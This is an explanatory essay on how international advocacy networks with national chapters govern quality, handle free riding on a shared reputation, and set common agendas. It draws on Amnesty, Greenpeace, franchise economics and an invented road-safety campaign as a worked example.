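# Quality control and mission drift in international advocacy networks with national chapters

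## What a network of national chapters is and how it can go wrong

A federated network is a group of legally separate national organisations that share a name, a purpose and some common rules. Many international campaigns, charities and professional bodies take this form, among them Amnesty International, Greenpeace and Médecins Sans Frontières. Each national organisation is a chapter, although networks also use the terms section, affiliate or national society. An international board and secretariat, together called the centre, act for the whole network. Federations also exist within single countries. *Federated charities*, a briefing paper by NPC for British charities and their funders, defines one as a central body and at least two local ones under a single identity. *How do federated models respond to the challenges facing charities?* (Legraien, 2026) reports from the regulator's figures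 that 13% of charities in England and Wales with incomes above £500,000 belong to a federated structure, against 2% of smaller ones.

The Australian chapter of the human rights movement Amnesty International, for example, is a company under Australian law and had 4,871 members at the end of 2025. It employs its own staff, who cost A$8.4 million that year, according to Amnesty International Australia's *Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). Its directors are unpaid. Members elect seven of them for three-year terms, and the board can appoint up to two more. The elections are partly indirect, because members in each of seven regions choose the people who will vote at the annual general meeting, according to the chapter's *Democracy in Action*.

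The chapter raises nearly all its money from the Australian public and takes none from governments or political groups. Of its A$24.3 million income in 2025, about A$17.2 million came from regular donors who give A$30 every four weeks on average. That implies roughly 44,000 regular donors, about nine for every member with a say in who runs the organisation.

The centre owns the network's name. Under the version of its Statute that Amnesty International (2017) adopted in Rome, the International Secretariat registers the trademarks and licenses them to the chapters. Such a name licence is a contract that lets a chapter use the network's name and logo on conditions, and the centre can withdraw it. Amnesty International (2024) has since amended the Statute, so individual articles may have changed.

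In return for using the name, the chapter pays the centre and follows its rules. Its yearly contribution depends on its financial results and can vary widely. It was A$83,050 for 2024 and A$3.5 million, including restricted gifts, for 2025. The chapter must submit any plans for research on abuses in Australia to the Secretariat's quality control. It must also meet Core Standards for governance and operations and carry out the decisions of the Global Assembly, the movement's highest body, where each chapter has one vote. Amnesty International Australia's *March 2026 Board meeting public report* (2026) records that the directors noted the chapter's self-assessment on governance for that year. Some networks rely on accreditation, a formal decision that a chapter meets the network's standards. The centre usually reviews this decision at fixed intervals.

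Other networks fill their boards differently. Médecins Sans Frontières draws on former staff and volunteers, and the Catholic network Caritas draws on bishops' conferences, according to the Center for Global Development. A chapter's leaders may therefore answer at home to donors, members, colleagues or a church, and the centre has to work with whichever group that is.

### Why campaigns build chapters, and what chapters give up

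Campaigns set up national chapters mainly for legitimacy, even though running everything from one office would avoid most problems with quality control and mission drift. International campaigns have few means of coercion, so their influence depends heavily on whether people accept their right to speak, and most are still based in richer countries (Schmitz, 2020, *International NGOs*). A national organisation with members in its own country can say whom it represents.

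A national chapter also has better access to governments. Dieleman, Greijn and colleagues (2019), in *Internationally Networked NGOs*, interviewed six leaders of five networks with Dutch ties. Mandla Nkomo, who directed the southern African arm of the development network Solidaridad, said that a Dutch director lobbying an African government would face suspicion about his agenda. All the leaders named local knowledge as a strong reason to work through a network. They had already chosen the model, so their testimony is better evidence of what organisations hope to gain than of what chapters deliver.

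A national chapter also gives supporters an organization to join and vote in. It can hold a legal status that a foreign office would struggle to obtain. The Australian chapter, for example, pays no income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts. Amnesty International UK's *Governance* page describes two separate legal entities, a membership section and a charitable trust. The same campaign may need a different legal structure in each country, and only local people are likely to know which one.

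Membership of an international network affects the safety of local members. For years Amnesty did not let members work on abuses in their own country; under the Statute that Amnesty International (2011) adopted, the international bodies were responsible for that work. One effect was that local members did not have to investigate their own government. By 2017 chapters could plan research at home, under central quality control. But a foreign connection can also put people at risk. Dieleman and colleagues found that partners of RNW Media, a Dutch organisation that runs online spaces for young people, had asked it not to publish their activities in the Middle East on its international website. Governments that dislike a chapter can call it an agent of foreign interests, restrict its funding or refuse to register it. The best protection in the guide was a local following large enough that those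 in power find it hard to ignore.

The main thing a chapter gives up is control over its own future. Amnesty International Ireland's *Constitution* (2021) adopts the international Statute and any later amendment that the movement's international council passes, so the chapter has agreed in advance to any changes in those rules. An older organisation that joins a network may also give up its name and, with it, part of its history. That makes leaving harder, particularly if the organisation has come to depend on income from donors it can reach only as a member.

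A chapter is also exposed to reputational spillover, which is harm to its standing or income caused by the conduct of another chapter or of the centre. Outsiders who see the same logo in forty countries have little reason to ask which chapter was responsible. A chapter that bears only part of the harm from its own failures is also somewhat tempted to leave others to protect the shared reputation.

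### Who has the last word

Unlike the head office of a business, which owns its branches, the centre of an advocacy network generally does not own its chapters. *Global Integration without Ownership* (Ebrahim, Brown and Batliwala, 2015) calls this weak ownership, meaning that the centre has little formal authority over the units it has to coordinate. *Governance for global integration* (Ebrahim, Brown and Batliwala, 2022) compares ten international advocacy organisations that had reformed their governance to act more coherently, and distinguishes four structures: federation, confederation, network and constituency backbone.

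The ordinary sense of these words is a rough guide to where final authority lies, and a useful test is what happens to a chapter that loses a vote. In a federation, it has to comply, because international bodies have final authority on common matters, even though the chapters elect them. Amnesty fits this description fairly well. Its Global Assembly sets binding policy, and its International Board can suspend a chapter or end its membership to protect the movement. Yet Amnesty International Australia's *Constitution* (2025) defines the movement as partly "a federation of autonomous national organizations" and partly a company registered in London, which suggests that real networks may not match any textbook type exactly.

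In a confederation, the member organisations keep final authority, and the centre has only the powers they give it. A member outvoted on a matter within those powers must accept the decision, but it decides everything else for itself. UNDP's *An Overview of International NGOs in Development Cooperation* describes Oxfam Canada as an autonomous organisation with its own governance inside the Oxfam International confederation.

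A network in the narrow sense is looser still. Its members choose which campaigns to share, decide their own conduct, and can usually opt out of a campaign if they dislike a decision. They may still govern the common body tightly. WFM-IGP's *Organizational Structure* describes an international advocacy organisation whose member organisations form a congress, elect the board, admit new members and approve external policies. These powers let the members control what the centre says in their name, but do not give it authority over their own statements.

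"Constituency backbone" is the least familiar of the four terms. The constituency is the people a campaign speaks for, such as street traders or residents of informal settlements, and the backbone is a body that supports their organisations. On that reading, the organised constituency has final authority and the secretariat works for it. Other networks borrow part of the idea. ActionAid, an anti-poverty network, reserves board seats at every level for representatives of local communities, and spends a good deal on meetings as a result.

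Ebrahim and colleagues did not recommend one structure for every network. The headquarters they studied combined formal powers with informal influence, and gave chapters rights over some decisions to secure their commitment to common goals. Formal rules don't fully show who holds power. ICS Centre's *Accelerating Inclusive Power Shift* (2022), a study of about twenty international organisations, found that members with large incomes had extra votes in some confederations and that secretariats kept considerable power by controlling agendas and final drafts.

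### Five kinds of trouble

Legraien reported that the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, has noted disputes inside federations and the difficulty parent charities have in getting branches to carry out their policies. Those complaints cover several distinct problems, which an invented example helps to separate. Suppose a campaign called Safer Roads has chapters in thirty countries, publishes research on crashes and lobbies for laws that would reduce them.

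A quality failure is work or conduct, by a chapter or by the centre, that falls below the network's own standards. For example, a chapter might issue a report that counts the same deaths twice because nobody compared the police records with the hospital records. A quality failure does not require bad faith, and it can also be conduct unrelated to research, such as a manager bullying staff.

In a second country, the chapter's director puts the Safer Roads logo on a leaflet for a mayoral candidate. This is brand misuse, which means using the network's name for purposes, statements or conduct it has not authorised. The leaflet would be misuse even if it were accurate and the candidate had an excellent record on pedestrian crossings.

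Elsewhere, the transport ministry has become a chapter's main funder. Officials now read the chapter's press releases before they go out, and the chapter has stopped criticising the ministry's new motorway. This is capture, which means that an outside interest controls the chapter's decisions. That interest could also be a car manufacturer or a single large donor. Government funding does not prove capture without evidence that the government also controls the chapter's decisions.

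A fourth chapter loses a vote on speed cameras, leaves the network, and carries on under a new name with most of its staff. The new organisation is a splinter, as is one set up by a faction that the centre has expelled. A splinter may result from a serious failure or from an honest disagreement that no compromise could settle, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which side kept to the original purpose.

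Mission drift is slower. It is a lasting change in what an organisation does that its members have not decided on and that its stated purpose does not support. For example, a chapter begins to sell driving lessons to pay its rent. Ten years later the lessons occupy nearly all the staff and the lobbying has stopped, but the members never chose this. If they had debated the question and voted to turn the chapter into a driving school, it would not have drifted, although outsiders might think the choice a poor one and the centre might want its name back.

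The leaders of a chapter in a country with few cars and many motorcycles might argue at the international assembly that helmets deserve more money than speed limits. If they publish their reasons, as the rules allow, lose the vote and carry out the common policy, nothing has gone wrong. A centre that treats such a chapter as disloyal will lose the local knowledge it built chapters to gain.

In practice these problems usually overlap, since a captured chapter may well also publish bad research and drift from its purpose. Identifying which came first still helps, because the remedies differ. A printed correction fixes a double count but doesn't help a chapter whose press releases go through a ministry.

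### Why advocacy is hard to check

Quality control is easier when a network delivers a service. Home-Start UK, the national body for 167 local charities that support families, reviews them against its own written standards, including those on safeguarding and family practice. An assessor can check whether volunteers were trained and whether anyone followed up a report of a child at risk. Home-Start's co-chief executive told Legraien that local charities cite the reviews when they bid for public money. Numbers also help, though they have limits. Local branches of the mental health charity Mind supported 664,000 people in 2024–25, but that figure measures reach much more than the quality of support. Even at Home-Start, the co-chief executive conceded a continual tension between local autonomy and national consistency.

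A chapter that campaigns produces reports, public statements and private conversations with lawmakers. An assessor can check the facts in a report, but much of the work's value depends on judgements about which abuses to investigate, how far to trust a witness, and whether to condemn a draft law or bargain for amendments. Competent people can disagree about each of these. The centre may also know less about the country than the chapter does, so a statement that looks timid to the centre may be the boldest that anyone could safely publish in that country.

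Results settle few of these arguments, because laws take years to change, many groups push at once, and opponents may deny that the change was an improvement. Amnesty International Charity funds work by Amnesty's Secretariat. Its *Report and financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2025) lists as an achievement that Amnesty "contributed to the strengthening" of European Union rules on trade in equipment that police can use for torture. The wording is properly cautious, since Amnesty worked alongside a coalition of more than 85 organisations and no measurement could divide the credit among them. Amnesty's contribution is easier to trace in the case of an activist who had fled Iraq, obtained leave to remain in Canada and credited Amnesty's letter of support. A network that judged its chapters by results of the second kind would push them towards small, attributable successes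 and away from work on legislation.

Scholars have not overcome this difficulty. *Governing International Advocacy NGOs* (Brown, Ebrahim and Batliwala, 2012) compared ten organisations in fields from the environment to human rights and drew six propositions linking governance and accountability to effectiveness. Ten varied cases can suggest such links, but they cannot show how much a given form of oversight improves a campaign's work.

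So centres mostly check how a chapter or research team reaches its conclusions. The trustees of Amnesty International Charity count errors or bias in research reports among the risks to its reputation, and they rely on the Secretariat's own research and policy teams for quality assurance. These teams have the expertise to catch a weak source or a legal mistake before publication, but they are less likely to notice a bias they share with the author.

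## Why a chapter may neglect a reputation it shares

Checking sources, training staff and following up complaints all cost a chapter money, but other chapters receive much of the benefit. A chapter can therefore free ride, enjoying the shared reputation while leaving others to protect it. Economists would call this reputation non-rival, because one chapter's use of the trusted name leaves no less for the rest. It is also excludable, because the centre can withdraw a chapter's licence to use the name. *Green Clubs* (Van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) likewise describes the reputation that firms gain by joining an environmental standard as non-rival and excludable.

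### When care pays

A chapter that considers only its own interests will take care when

(p0 − p1)·L + q·V ≥ c

Here p0 is the yearly chance of a scandal if the chapter neglects its standards, and p1 is the chance if it takes care. L is the chapter's own loss from a scandal, and c is the yearly cost of care. The centre's power depends on q, the yearly chance that an audit finds neglect, and V, the value of the membership the chapter would then lose.

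Suppose one chapter of Safer Roads, the imaginary campaign, could cut its yearly chance of a scandal from 5% to 1% by spending €100,000 a year on checking its crash statistics and vetting its staff. A scandal would cost the chapter €1 million and the whole network, including that chapter, €10 million. The checks would therefore save the network an average of €400,000 a year (4% of €10 million), four times what they cost. But they would save the chapter only €40,000 a year, so paying for them would leave it €60,000 worse off.

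So the chapter neglects the checks unless q·V, the chance of detection times the value of membership to the chapter, reaches €60,000. Membership must be worth at least €300,000 if the chance of detection is 20%, and at least €600,000 if it is 10%.

Without audits, the chapter would take care only if it stood to lose at least €2.5 million, a quarter of the network's total loss. In a network of four equal chapters, each would lose that much, but with thirty, each would lose only about €333,000, and taking care would be worth about €13,000 a year to it. Free riding therefore gets worse as a network adds chapters, unless the centre's checks or the value of membership also grow.

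A chapter can only guess at p0 and p1, because scandals are rare. A board that has never experienced a scandal may well estimate p0 at closer to 1% than 5%, which would make care seem hardly worthwhile.

### Why rich chapters are the hardest to discipline

A small chapter that lives on grants from the centre could lose most of its income if it lost its membership. A rich chapter that raises its own money would lose the name and its vote, but V is small if its donors would keep giving under a new name. If V were €50,000 in the example, q·V would be below €60,000 even if detection were certain. The centre may also hesitate to expel a chapter whose contributions pay the centre's staff, so a bad audit may have no consequences.

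Rich chapters still have reason to be careful. They usually have more income at risk, so L is larger too, and a chapter that stood to lose €3 million would pay for the checks without prompting. But if a rich chapter judges its risks differently from the rest of the network, the centre has few ways to change its mind.

Chen and Sacks (2017), in *Going Along or Going Independent?*, reached a related result with a different model, in which a local charity can pool its funds with a national body, use what that body produces, and later leave with most of the knowledge. In their main numerical example, a chapter with less than about 27% of the combined size stayed for good, and one with more than 82% never joined. Chapters in between joined and then left, and the larger ones left sooner. A chapter also stayed for good if it would lose at least about 14% of what it had built up by leaving.

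The model concerns services and includes no shared reputation, so it supports only the part of the argument about V. There are also few real cases. Several chapters of the Alzheimer's Association in the United States broke away in late 2015 and early 2016, including those in Los Angeles, New York City and San Diego, which Chen and Sacks note were among its largest. They knew of no detailed data on such departures that would allow a wider test. They also found that forcing a chapter to stay can reduce the total benefit, particularly if the chapter is large or its mission differs much from the national one. A network that made leaving ruinous would get more obedience but might serve people less well.

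### When the name itself loses value

So far V has been fixed, but membership of a respected network is worth more than membership of a disgraced one. The economist Jean Tirole built this into the first formal theory of group reputation, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993). The theory starts from the fact that outsiders see individual conduct imperfectly. If they saw none of it, members would have no reason to behave well, and if they saw all of it, they would judge each member separately and the group's reputation would not matter.

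One version of his model is close to a federated network. The workers of a cooperative share its income, and customers know the average quality of its past products but not who made which. The firm sometimes discovers that a worker has done poor work and dismisses him. Some workers always do good work and some never do. The rest do it when

G/(1 − δ) < δ·P·Z

where G is the effort that good work costs in each period and δ is the weight a worker gives to the next period. P is the income from a place in the firm, and δ·Z is the expected time in the firm that poor work would cost him, with later periods counting for less. The left side is the cost of a career of good work, and the right side is the income he would lose through dismissal. G corresponds to c in the chapter's condition, and the right side to q·V.

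The theory's new element is that P depends on the firm's reputation. When customers expect good products, they pay more, which makes a place in the firm worth keeping, so the threat of dismissal works. The same threat may be too weak if customers expect poor products. Two firms with the same kinds of workers and the same rules can therefore settle at different, self-sustaining levels of quality.

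The same could happen to Safer Roads. If a scandal in another country halved the value of membership to €150,000, a 20% chance of detection would give the centre a deterrent worth only €30,000. Adding the €40,000 that the chapter saves for itself gives €70,000, which is less than the €100,000 cost of taking care, so a chapter that used to take care would stop. To restore the incentive, the centre would have to double the chance of detection to 40% just after losing income and goodwill.

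Tirole also showed how the effects of one bad episode can last. In his example of corruption, everyone alive at one moment takes bribes because the gain is briefly very large. Clients then distrust newcomers too, since they can't tell newcomers from their elders. If the suspicion lasts long enough, newcomers also gain more from corruption than from honesty, and they become corrupt in turn. A one-period crackdown has no lasting effect. He claimed no general result from this example, but the published version, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), sets out the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

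Tirole did not test this theory on data. The firm in his model also replaces a dismissed worker at once and at no cost, whereas a network's only chapter in a country knows that the centre may wait years for another if it expels it.

### How franchise chains handle the problem

Economists have studied this problem far more in businesses than in charities. A driver who stops for one night at a roadside motel can't judge the rooms in advance and probably won't come back, so the owner has little reason to keep them clean. A chain's name reassures the driver, but each owner can then save on cleaning while the chain takes the blame.

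A chain can either own its outlets and hire managers, or license the name to franchisees, who run outlets as their own businesses. Silkoset (2016), in *Differential Effects of Plural Governance Mechanisms in Limiting Shirkers and Free Riders*, associates franchisees with an incentive to free ride and hired managers with an incentive to shirk. A franchisee keeps the profit, so he works hard but also gains by spending less on quality. A manager on a salary gains little from working hard or from cutting quality. James Brickley and Frederick Dark's 1987 study of franchising was an early attempt to explain a chain's choice between the two arrangements by the incentive problems each creates.

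Klein, in *Economics of Franchise Contracts*, examined how chains get franchisees to perform well. Chains rely on the threat of termination, and they avoid large entry fees because these make it harder to terminate a franchisee who performs badly. The threat works because the franchisee would lose a premium, the income that comes with the contract, which is the same as V. When a chain would need a very large premium to secure good performance, it tends to own the outlet instead.

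Benefits that arrive every year, such as shared research or joint fundraising, should give the centre of an advocacy network more leverage over a chapter than anything it grants once at admission. But the centre generally can't buy out a chapter that misbehaves. It could open its own office in the country, but it would then lose much of the local legitimacy that campaigns build chapters to gain.

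The business evidence also needs some care, because a pattern that recurs across chains doesn't prove that free riding is the cause. Lafontaine and Slade reviewed studies of when chains franchise and when they own their outlets, and judged that the findings agreed with one another better than with the standard theory. They responded by adding neglected features to the theory.

Oster (1996), in *Nonprofit organizations and their local affiliates*, applied the economics of organisational form to charities with local branches. Chen and Sacks summarise her 1996 work as naming five features that set nonprofits apart: what they produce, their reliance on fundraising, their poor access to capital, their use of volunteers, and the lack of a measure like profit for judging managers. The last matters most for discipline. A chain can compare sales and complaints across outlets, but a network's centre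 has few figures that would show which chapter is free-riding on the others' reputation.

### Clubs that vouch for their members

Whole organisations face the same difficulty as chapters, because donors who read about one dishonest charity may trust all charities less. Gugerty, Tremblay-Boire and Prakash (2016), in *Regulation by Reputation*, call this a contamination problem. One response is a voluntary accountability club, whose members accept rules stricter than the law and hope that funders will reward them. Gugerty and Prakash, in *Voluntary Regulation of NGOs and Nonprofits*, treat membership as a signal to people who can't see how an organisation is run. A federated network resembles such a club, in which chapters are rewarded with the use of the shared name.

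Membership in an accountability club is a weak signal of quality if members can ignore the rules, but strict rules cost money and put applicants off. Tremblay-Boire and colleagues compared 224 nonprofit accountability clubs and found that monitoring and penalties were more common in clubs that focus on fundraising, clubs that certify members, and older clubs. Clubs with a global membership were less likely to have them than clubs in a single country. That is discouraging for international networks, although they give their chapters a name and often money, which is much more than most clubs offer members.

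The best-documented international case is the INGO Accountability Charter. Eleven international organisations signed it in 2006, according to Accountable Now (2026), which now runs it. Members reported each year on 36 facts about themselves and 20 performance indicators. An independent panel reviewed the reports, and members could be expelled for breaking the commitments. Annual fees ran from €1,000 to €25,000, with the top rate for organisations with incomes above €1 billion.

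Crack (2017), in *The Regulation of International NGOS*, interviewed 26 people about the Charter, sixteen of them from eleven member organisations. All agreed that its main attraction was legitimacy. Yet no major donor made membership a condition of funding, and no interviewee said that it had helped to keep or raise income, which suggests that few funders took the Charter as a signal. Staff in the national offices of large networks often knew little about it.

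A former board member of Accountable Now wrote in its *Seven Years at the Frontlines of Accountability* that a persistent lack of resources led the club to join another network, the Accountability Lab, in 2024. Its members shared an interest in the standard but did not pay enough to keep the club independent.

### Do people who believe in the cause free ride?

One objection to all this is that people join campaigns because they believe in them, and would not knowingly harm colleagues abroad to save money. A small change to the condition shows how much this could matter. Let a be the weight that a chapter gives to other chapters' losses compared with its own, and M the size of those losses:

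(p0 − p1)·(L + a·M) + q·V ≥ c

In the invented example, M is €9 million. Even with no audits, the chapter takes care once a reaches one-sixth, so staff don't have to weigh losses elsewhere as heavily as their own. They only need to count a euro lost elsewhere as about 17 cents lost at home.

Crack's interviews give the objection some support. Thirteen of the sixteen people from member organisations said that joining was partly a defence against criticism, which fits self-interest. But thirteen also named learning from other members as one of the main benefits, and six said the panel's feedback had led to real improvements. One organisation set up an anonymous channel for whistle-blowers within two years of the panel's advice. Self-interest alone also doesn't easily explain why members kept paying for a club that donors barely noticed. Crack concluded that members had both kinds of motive.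 She also warned that her interviewees had an interest in appearing accountable, and people from organisations that never joined might have given a less flattering account.

Belief in the cause can also lead a chapter to neglect quality control. The €100,000 that Safer Roads would spend on checks could pay for a campaign on speed limits, and a director who thinks the campaign will save lives may skip the checks for unselfish reasons. Nobody keeps the money, as a franchisee would, but the harm to other chapters is the same. The objection therefore weakens the free-rider model but does not refute it. Chapters still face pressure to neglect the reputation they share, and how far they give in depends on how much they care about one another and how clearly they see the risk.

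### What if people disagree about quality?

A more damaging objection is that the condition assumes that everyone can recognise care. Although a missing receipt is probably a sign of neglect, an auditor who thinks a report is too timid may simply disagree with the chapter's judgement.

Suppose a careful chapter also has a yearly chance r of failing an audit and losing its membership. Care then reduces the risk of expulsion only from q to r, so the deterrent is (q − r)·V. If q is 20% and r is 5%, membership must be worth €400,000, rather than €300,000, to produce the €60,000 deterrent that the example requires. If auditors can't tell good work from bad, q equals r, and the threat of expulsion has no effect on care, however large the threat is, though it may still make chapters imitate whatever the auditors like.

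This happened in a mild form under the Charter. Crack found that campaigners thought the Charter's discussions centred on aid organisations, which can name the people who use a well or take out a loan. Campaigners find it harder to say whom they serve, especially when they speak for animals or future generations. Janet Dalziell of Greenpeace International, who sat on the Charter's board, said the concerns came from organisations funded by governments and large donors. Greenpeace takes no such money, and she called the discussion "just irrelevant for us". Another campaigner suggested some organisations stayed out of the Charter because they feared being judged by a framework that didn't fit them.

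The free-rider model is therefore most useful for matters chapters already agree on, such as honest accounts, child protection and accurate quotation. When chapters disagree on a political judgement, the network needs a way to settle the disagreement before it can sensibly penalise any of them.

### Several masters

Even a chapter that shares the centre's idea of quality may have good reason to act otherwise, because it has other people to satisfy. Economists call someone who acts on another's behalf an agent, and the person they act for a principal. A chapter is an agent with several principals. The *INGO Charter* lists the groups to which its signatories are accountable, including the people whose rights they defend, members, staff, donors, partners, regulators, the general public, and even those whose policies or behaviour the signatories want to change.

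These groups can want incompatible things. Suppose a funder will withdraw €50,000 from the Safer Roads chapter if a report comes out late, and proper checks would delay it. Care now costs the chapter €150,000, so q·V has to reach €110,000. At a 20% chance of detection, membership would have to be worth €550,000. This can happen even if the funder doesn't want bad research, as long as it cares more about the deadline than the centre does.

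The centre is often the most distant of the bodies a chapter answers to. A director who angers the members at home may lose the next election, whereas the centre may take years to act. If an instruction from the centre conflicts with national law, the directors have to follow the law. A chapter can also use its obligations to one body as an excuse for failing another, and the centre may be unable to tell whether the excuse is true.

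A chapter that must report much the same information to several overseers also has less time for its other work. Seven of the sixteen people Crack interviewed at member organisations complained about the resources the Charter required. Six of the seven worked in aid or development, where donors already ask for detailed reports.

Funders and regulators can also help the centre. A regulator that inspects a chapter's accounts makes detection more likely at no cost to the network. Local Home-Start charities that cite their quality reviews when bidding for public money have their own reason to do well in those reviews. Where a funder or regulator already checks a chapter's finances thoroughly, the centre can rely on that work and use its own audits to check research and public statements, which outsiders seldom examine.

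## Who sets the agenda and how the mission changes

A network must decide what its common tasks are before it can penalise a chapter for neglecting one. Four powers largely determine those tasks: voting at the international assembly, controlling common funds, issuing research and positions, and vetoing what others propose. Different people can hold each power, so an assembly may vote for a campaign that gets no money, and a chapter may raise much of the network's income but have very few of its votes.

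### Equal votes or weighted votes

Under the statute in force in 1999, Amnesty International gave every chapter one vote and up to five more, depending mainly on how many local groups it had. Chapters with few groups could count individual members instead.

Votes were sometimes out of proportion to a chapter's size. At the 2015 council, Ghana's chapter had four votes for fewer than 10,000 members and activists, while Spain's had five for nearly 585,000, according to Amnesty International's *The New Governance Model Explained* (2017). Ghana qualified through its 180 local groups. Mexico's chapter had three votes. It reported 1.2 million activists, by far the most in the movement, but only about 3,000 members and an income of less than €500,000, which suggests that chapters defined "activist" differently.

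In 2017 the council considered two replacements, either a simpler weighting with at most three votes per chapter or one vote for every chapter, and chose the latter. The six chapters with the largest incomes had held 35 of the 209 votes in 2015, or about 17%, and equal voting roughly halved their share. One person in Spain's chapter now has about a sixtieth of the voting power of one person in Ghana's, based on the 2014 counts of members and activists combined. Whether that is fair depends on whether the assembly should represent people or countries.

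Greenpeace has made new chapters wait before they could vote. According to Plourde (2022), in *The geographic scope of environmental problems and the impact of internal support*, the Belgian chapter started in 1981 but could not vote until 1993, Luxembourg's waited eleven years, and Germany's waited one. During the wait, older chapters can judge whether a newcomer is reliable and also make policy for it.

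Amnesty International's Global Assembly also votes on who runs the centre. Under the 2017 Statute, it elects the International Board and can dismiss the whole Board by a two-thirds majority. A crisis over the Board's leadership dominated the Assembly's meeting in Bangkok in August 2024. Amnesty International Australia (2025) told its members that the rules allowed an investigation that could end in a recommendation to dismiss all of the Board's members.

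### Who controls the money

Thirteen chapters raised 80% of Amnesty International's €384 million income in 2022, according to *One Amnesty* (2024), its working paper on reforming the movement. The paper counts 68 chapters, of which 31 paid into the common funds and 37 depended on them. If each chapter has one vote, and the international members who belong to no chapter share one more, the thirteen have about 19% of the votes.

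The rich chapters are safer than that figure suggests, because the 2017 Statute requires a two-thirds majority to change how money moves between chapters, or 46 votes if all 69 are cast. The 37 recipients and the international members would still need the support of eight paying chapters. The paying chapters could block any such change by voting together, but the thirteen richest would need eleven allies to do so.

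Even so, the 2024 Assembly voted to raise the share of income going to poorer chapters from about 4% to 12%. At 2022 income, that would send them roughly €29 million more each year. If the two-thirds rule still applied and most chapters voted, some of the chapters that would pay for the increase must have supported it. This is some evidence that chapters consider one another's interests.

Chapters find paying harder than voting, however. The same Australian board report records that the chapter had asked to have its 2024 contribution waived and to return to paying gradually. In 2009 the movement aimed to pool 40% of gross income, but by 2022 it pooled only about a quarter. Chapters told the reformers that they feared having to cut staff and activities, and that spending less at home would eventually reduce everyone's income. Amnesty has long had one sanction for arrears. A chapter that has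 not paid in full for the previous two years loses its vote unless the assembly makes an exception.

The Assembly also has less control over spending than its formal rank implies. According to Amnesty International's working paper, the Assembly saw the accounts but did not vote on the global budget, which the Secretariat prepared and the Board approved. The Secretariat's leaders decided how to spend the Secretariat's share, and a committee of its staff distributed the money for poorer chapters. National boards decided how to spend the three-quarters of income that stayed with the chapters.

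### Research, positions and vetoes

Amnesty's Secretariat does most of the research and is responsible for ensuring that all chapters, including Amnesty International Australia, speak with one voice. The working paper assigns chapters every core activity except research, which they help to plan and host. After consulting the chapters, the centre decides the movement's position on a contested right, and the chapters must then keep to it. In practice, quality control also gives the Secretariat a veto over research that a chapter wants to publish.

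Chapters have more freedom to choose what to campaign on. Under the strategy for 2022 to 2030, each must spend 80% of its human rights budget on two common priorities and can spend the rest on the issues that matter most in its own country. A chapter that disliked a position could therefore say very little about it without breaking a rule.

A minority can veto a change through a voting threshold or through control of the agenda. The two-thirds rule lets just over a third of the votes stop any change to Amnesty's Statute or its system of contributions. The working paper proposed that a motion should reach the Assembly only if more than 60% of votes favoured discussing it. Most motions would then have needed more votes to be discussed than to pass, since passing takes only a simple majority.

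Delay is the least visible way for a board to veto members' decisions. In 2022 the Assembly noted that 20 of the 40 motions it attributed to 2017 remained incomplete, and it blamed the Board's unmanageable workload. A board that can't carry out all of the members' decisions has to choose among them.

### The case for a central agenda

The political scientist Wendy Wong has made the best-known argument that the distribution of these powers affects results. In *Internal Affairs* (2012), she argues that human rights organisations gain more influence when they set the agenda centrally and leave its implementation to local units. Setting the agenda covers who may propose or stop an issue, while implementation covers how supporters in each country promote it. In *Book Review*, Quarter stresses how far her argument departs from the usual view that the organisations with the most resources have the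 most influence.

Early Amnesty fits the argument closely. The Secretariat chose prisoners and assigned them to local groups, whose members wrote letters and raised money however they liked. Under the 1999 Statute, groups still had to accept the prisoners assigned to them and could adopt no others. A government holding one of these prisoners might hear from people in several countries who had the same facts and made the same demand. If each group had picked its own cases, the movement would probably have produced many letters about a few famous prisoners.

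Wong asked why some organisations became politically prominent and changed the standards by which people judge governments, while others did not. She compared campaigns, and she compared Amnesty with six other organisations: Anti-Slavery International, Human Rights Watch, Oxfam International, Médecins Sans Frontières, the International League of Human Rights and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

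Seven organisations are enough to make the explanation plausible, but they differ in much besides structure, including age, money and methods. Amnesty is a weak test of the theory because Wong had already developed her account of central agenda-setting from that case in *Centralizing Principles* (2008). Prominence may also strengthen central agenda-setting, since a famous secretariat can more easily persuade chapters to follow its lead. Prominence is not the same as success in freeing prisoners or changing laws.

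A larger study, Tran's *International NGO centralization and leader perceived effectiveness*, covered 152 international organisations based in the United States. Leaders of centralised organisations tended to rate their own effectiveness more highly than leaders of decentralised ones, but leaders of other organisations tended to rate the centralised ones lower. This doesn't refute Wong, because Tran measured overall centralisation, not the combination of a central agenda and local campaigning. It does suggest that a secretariat's confidence in central control is poor evidence that such control works.

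Wong later returned to the argument in OpenGlobalRights' *A time for change*, where she accepted that people in the global South had been right to question their part in a human rights agenda that others had largely set. A central agenda can make a network more influential but leave some members with little reason to regard the agenda as theirs.

### When central help worked for Greenpeace

Plourde asks more narrowly whether a chapter's protest is more likely to succeed when the secretariat or another chapter helps, for example by sending a ship, experts or trained climbers. The data come from an internal inventory that two investigators compiled for Greenpeace's board. It covers 102 protests and direct actions by the Belgian, British, Dutch, German and Luxembourg chapters in 1999 and 2000. The German chapter ran half of them, and the British records are incomplete.

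Three people with no connection to Greenpeace compared each protest's stated aim with its outcome. In 22 cases a company or government had clearly changed its conduct. The panel also counted as successes a few protests that had met a lesser aim of their own, which brought the success rate to about 30%. Of all the protests, 38% received help from elsewhere in Greenpeace, which raised the probability of success by 14% on average.

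That average hides a sharp difference between kinds of problem. Protests about international problems, such as shipments of plutonium, did better with help. Protests about problems within one country, such as the protection of a German forest, did better without it. Plourde used a probit model, which gives each protest a score and converts the score into a probability. Adding up the coefficients of the fullest version gives these scores, relative to an international problem without help:

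| Problem | With help | Without help |
|---|---:|---:|
| International | 7.4 | 0 |
| Local | 4.9 | 6.7 |

In such a model, a rise of three points can turn even odds into near certainty, so a gap of seven points is implausibly large. Gaps this large often appear when one group has almost no successes. Here that group was probably the unaided protests about international problems, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

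Greenpeace also did not hand out help at random, so chapters may have asked for it, or received it, when they already expected to win. Plourde could not rule this out statistically, but he read correspondence and interviewed 22 campaigners, whose accounts suggested that requests depended mainly on available resources and the need to keep activists motivated. The interviews took place more than fifteen years after the protests, although he tried to limit memory errors by sending interviewees press reports in advance.

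The interviews also suggest why help could do harm. A German campaigner described a forest expert who arrived in Bavaria with a Hamburg accent and did not know the local mayor. Help could also change a protest's focus. When the Dutch chapter wanted to oppose gas drilling in the Wadden Sea, which borders three countries, the other two chapters it approached refused because the protest did not fit their priorities. The secretariat offered support but wanted to talk about climate change. The protest stayed focused on gas drilling, while the secretariat held a climate exhibition aboard its ship, the *Rainbow Warrior*.

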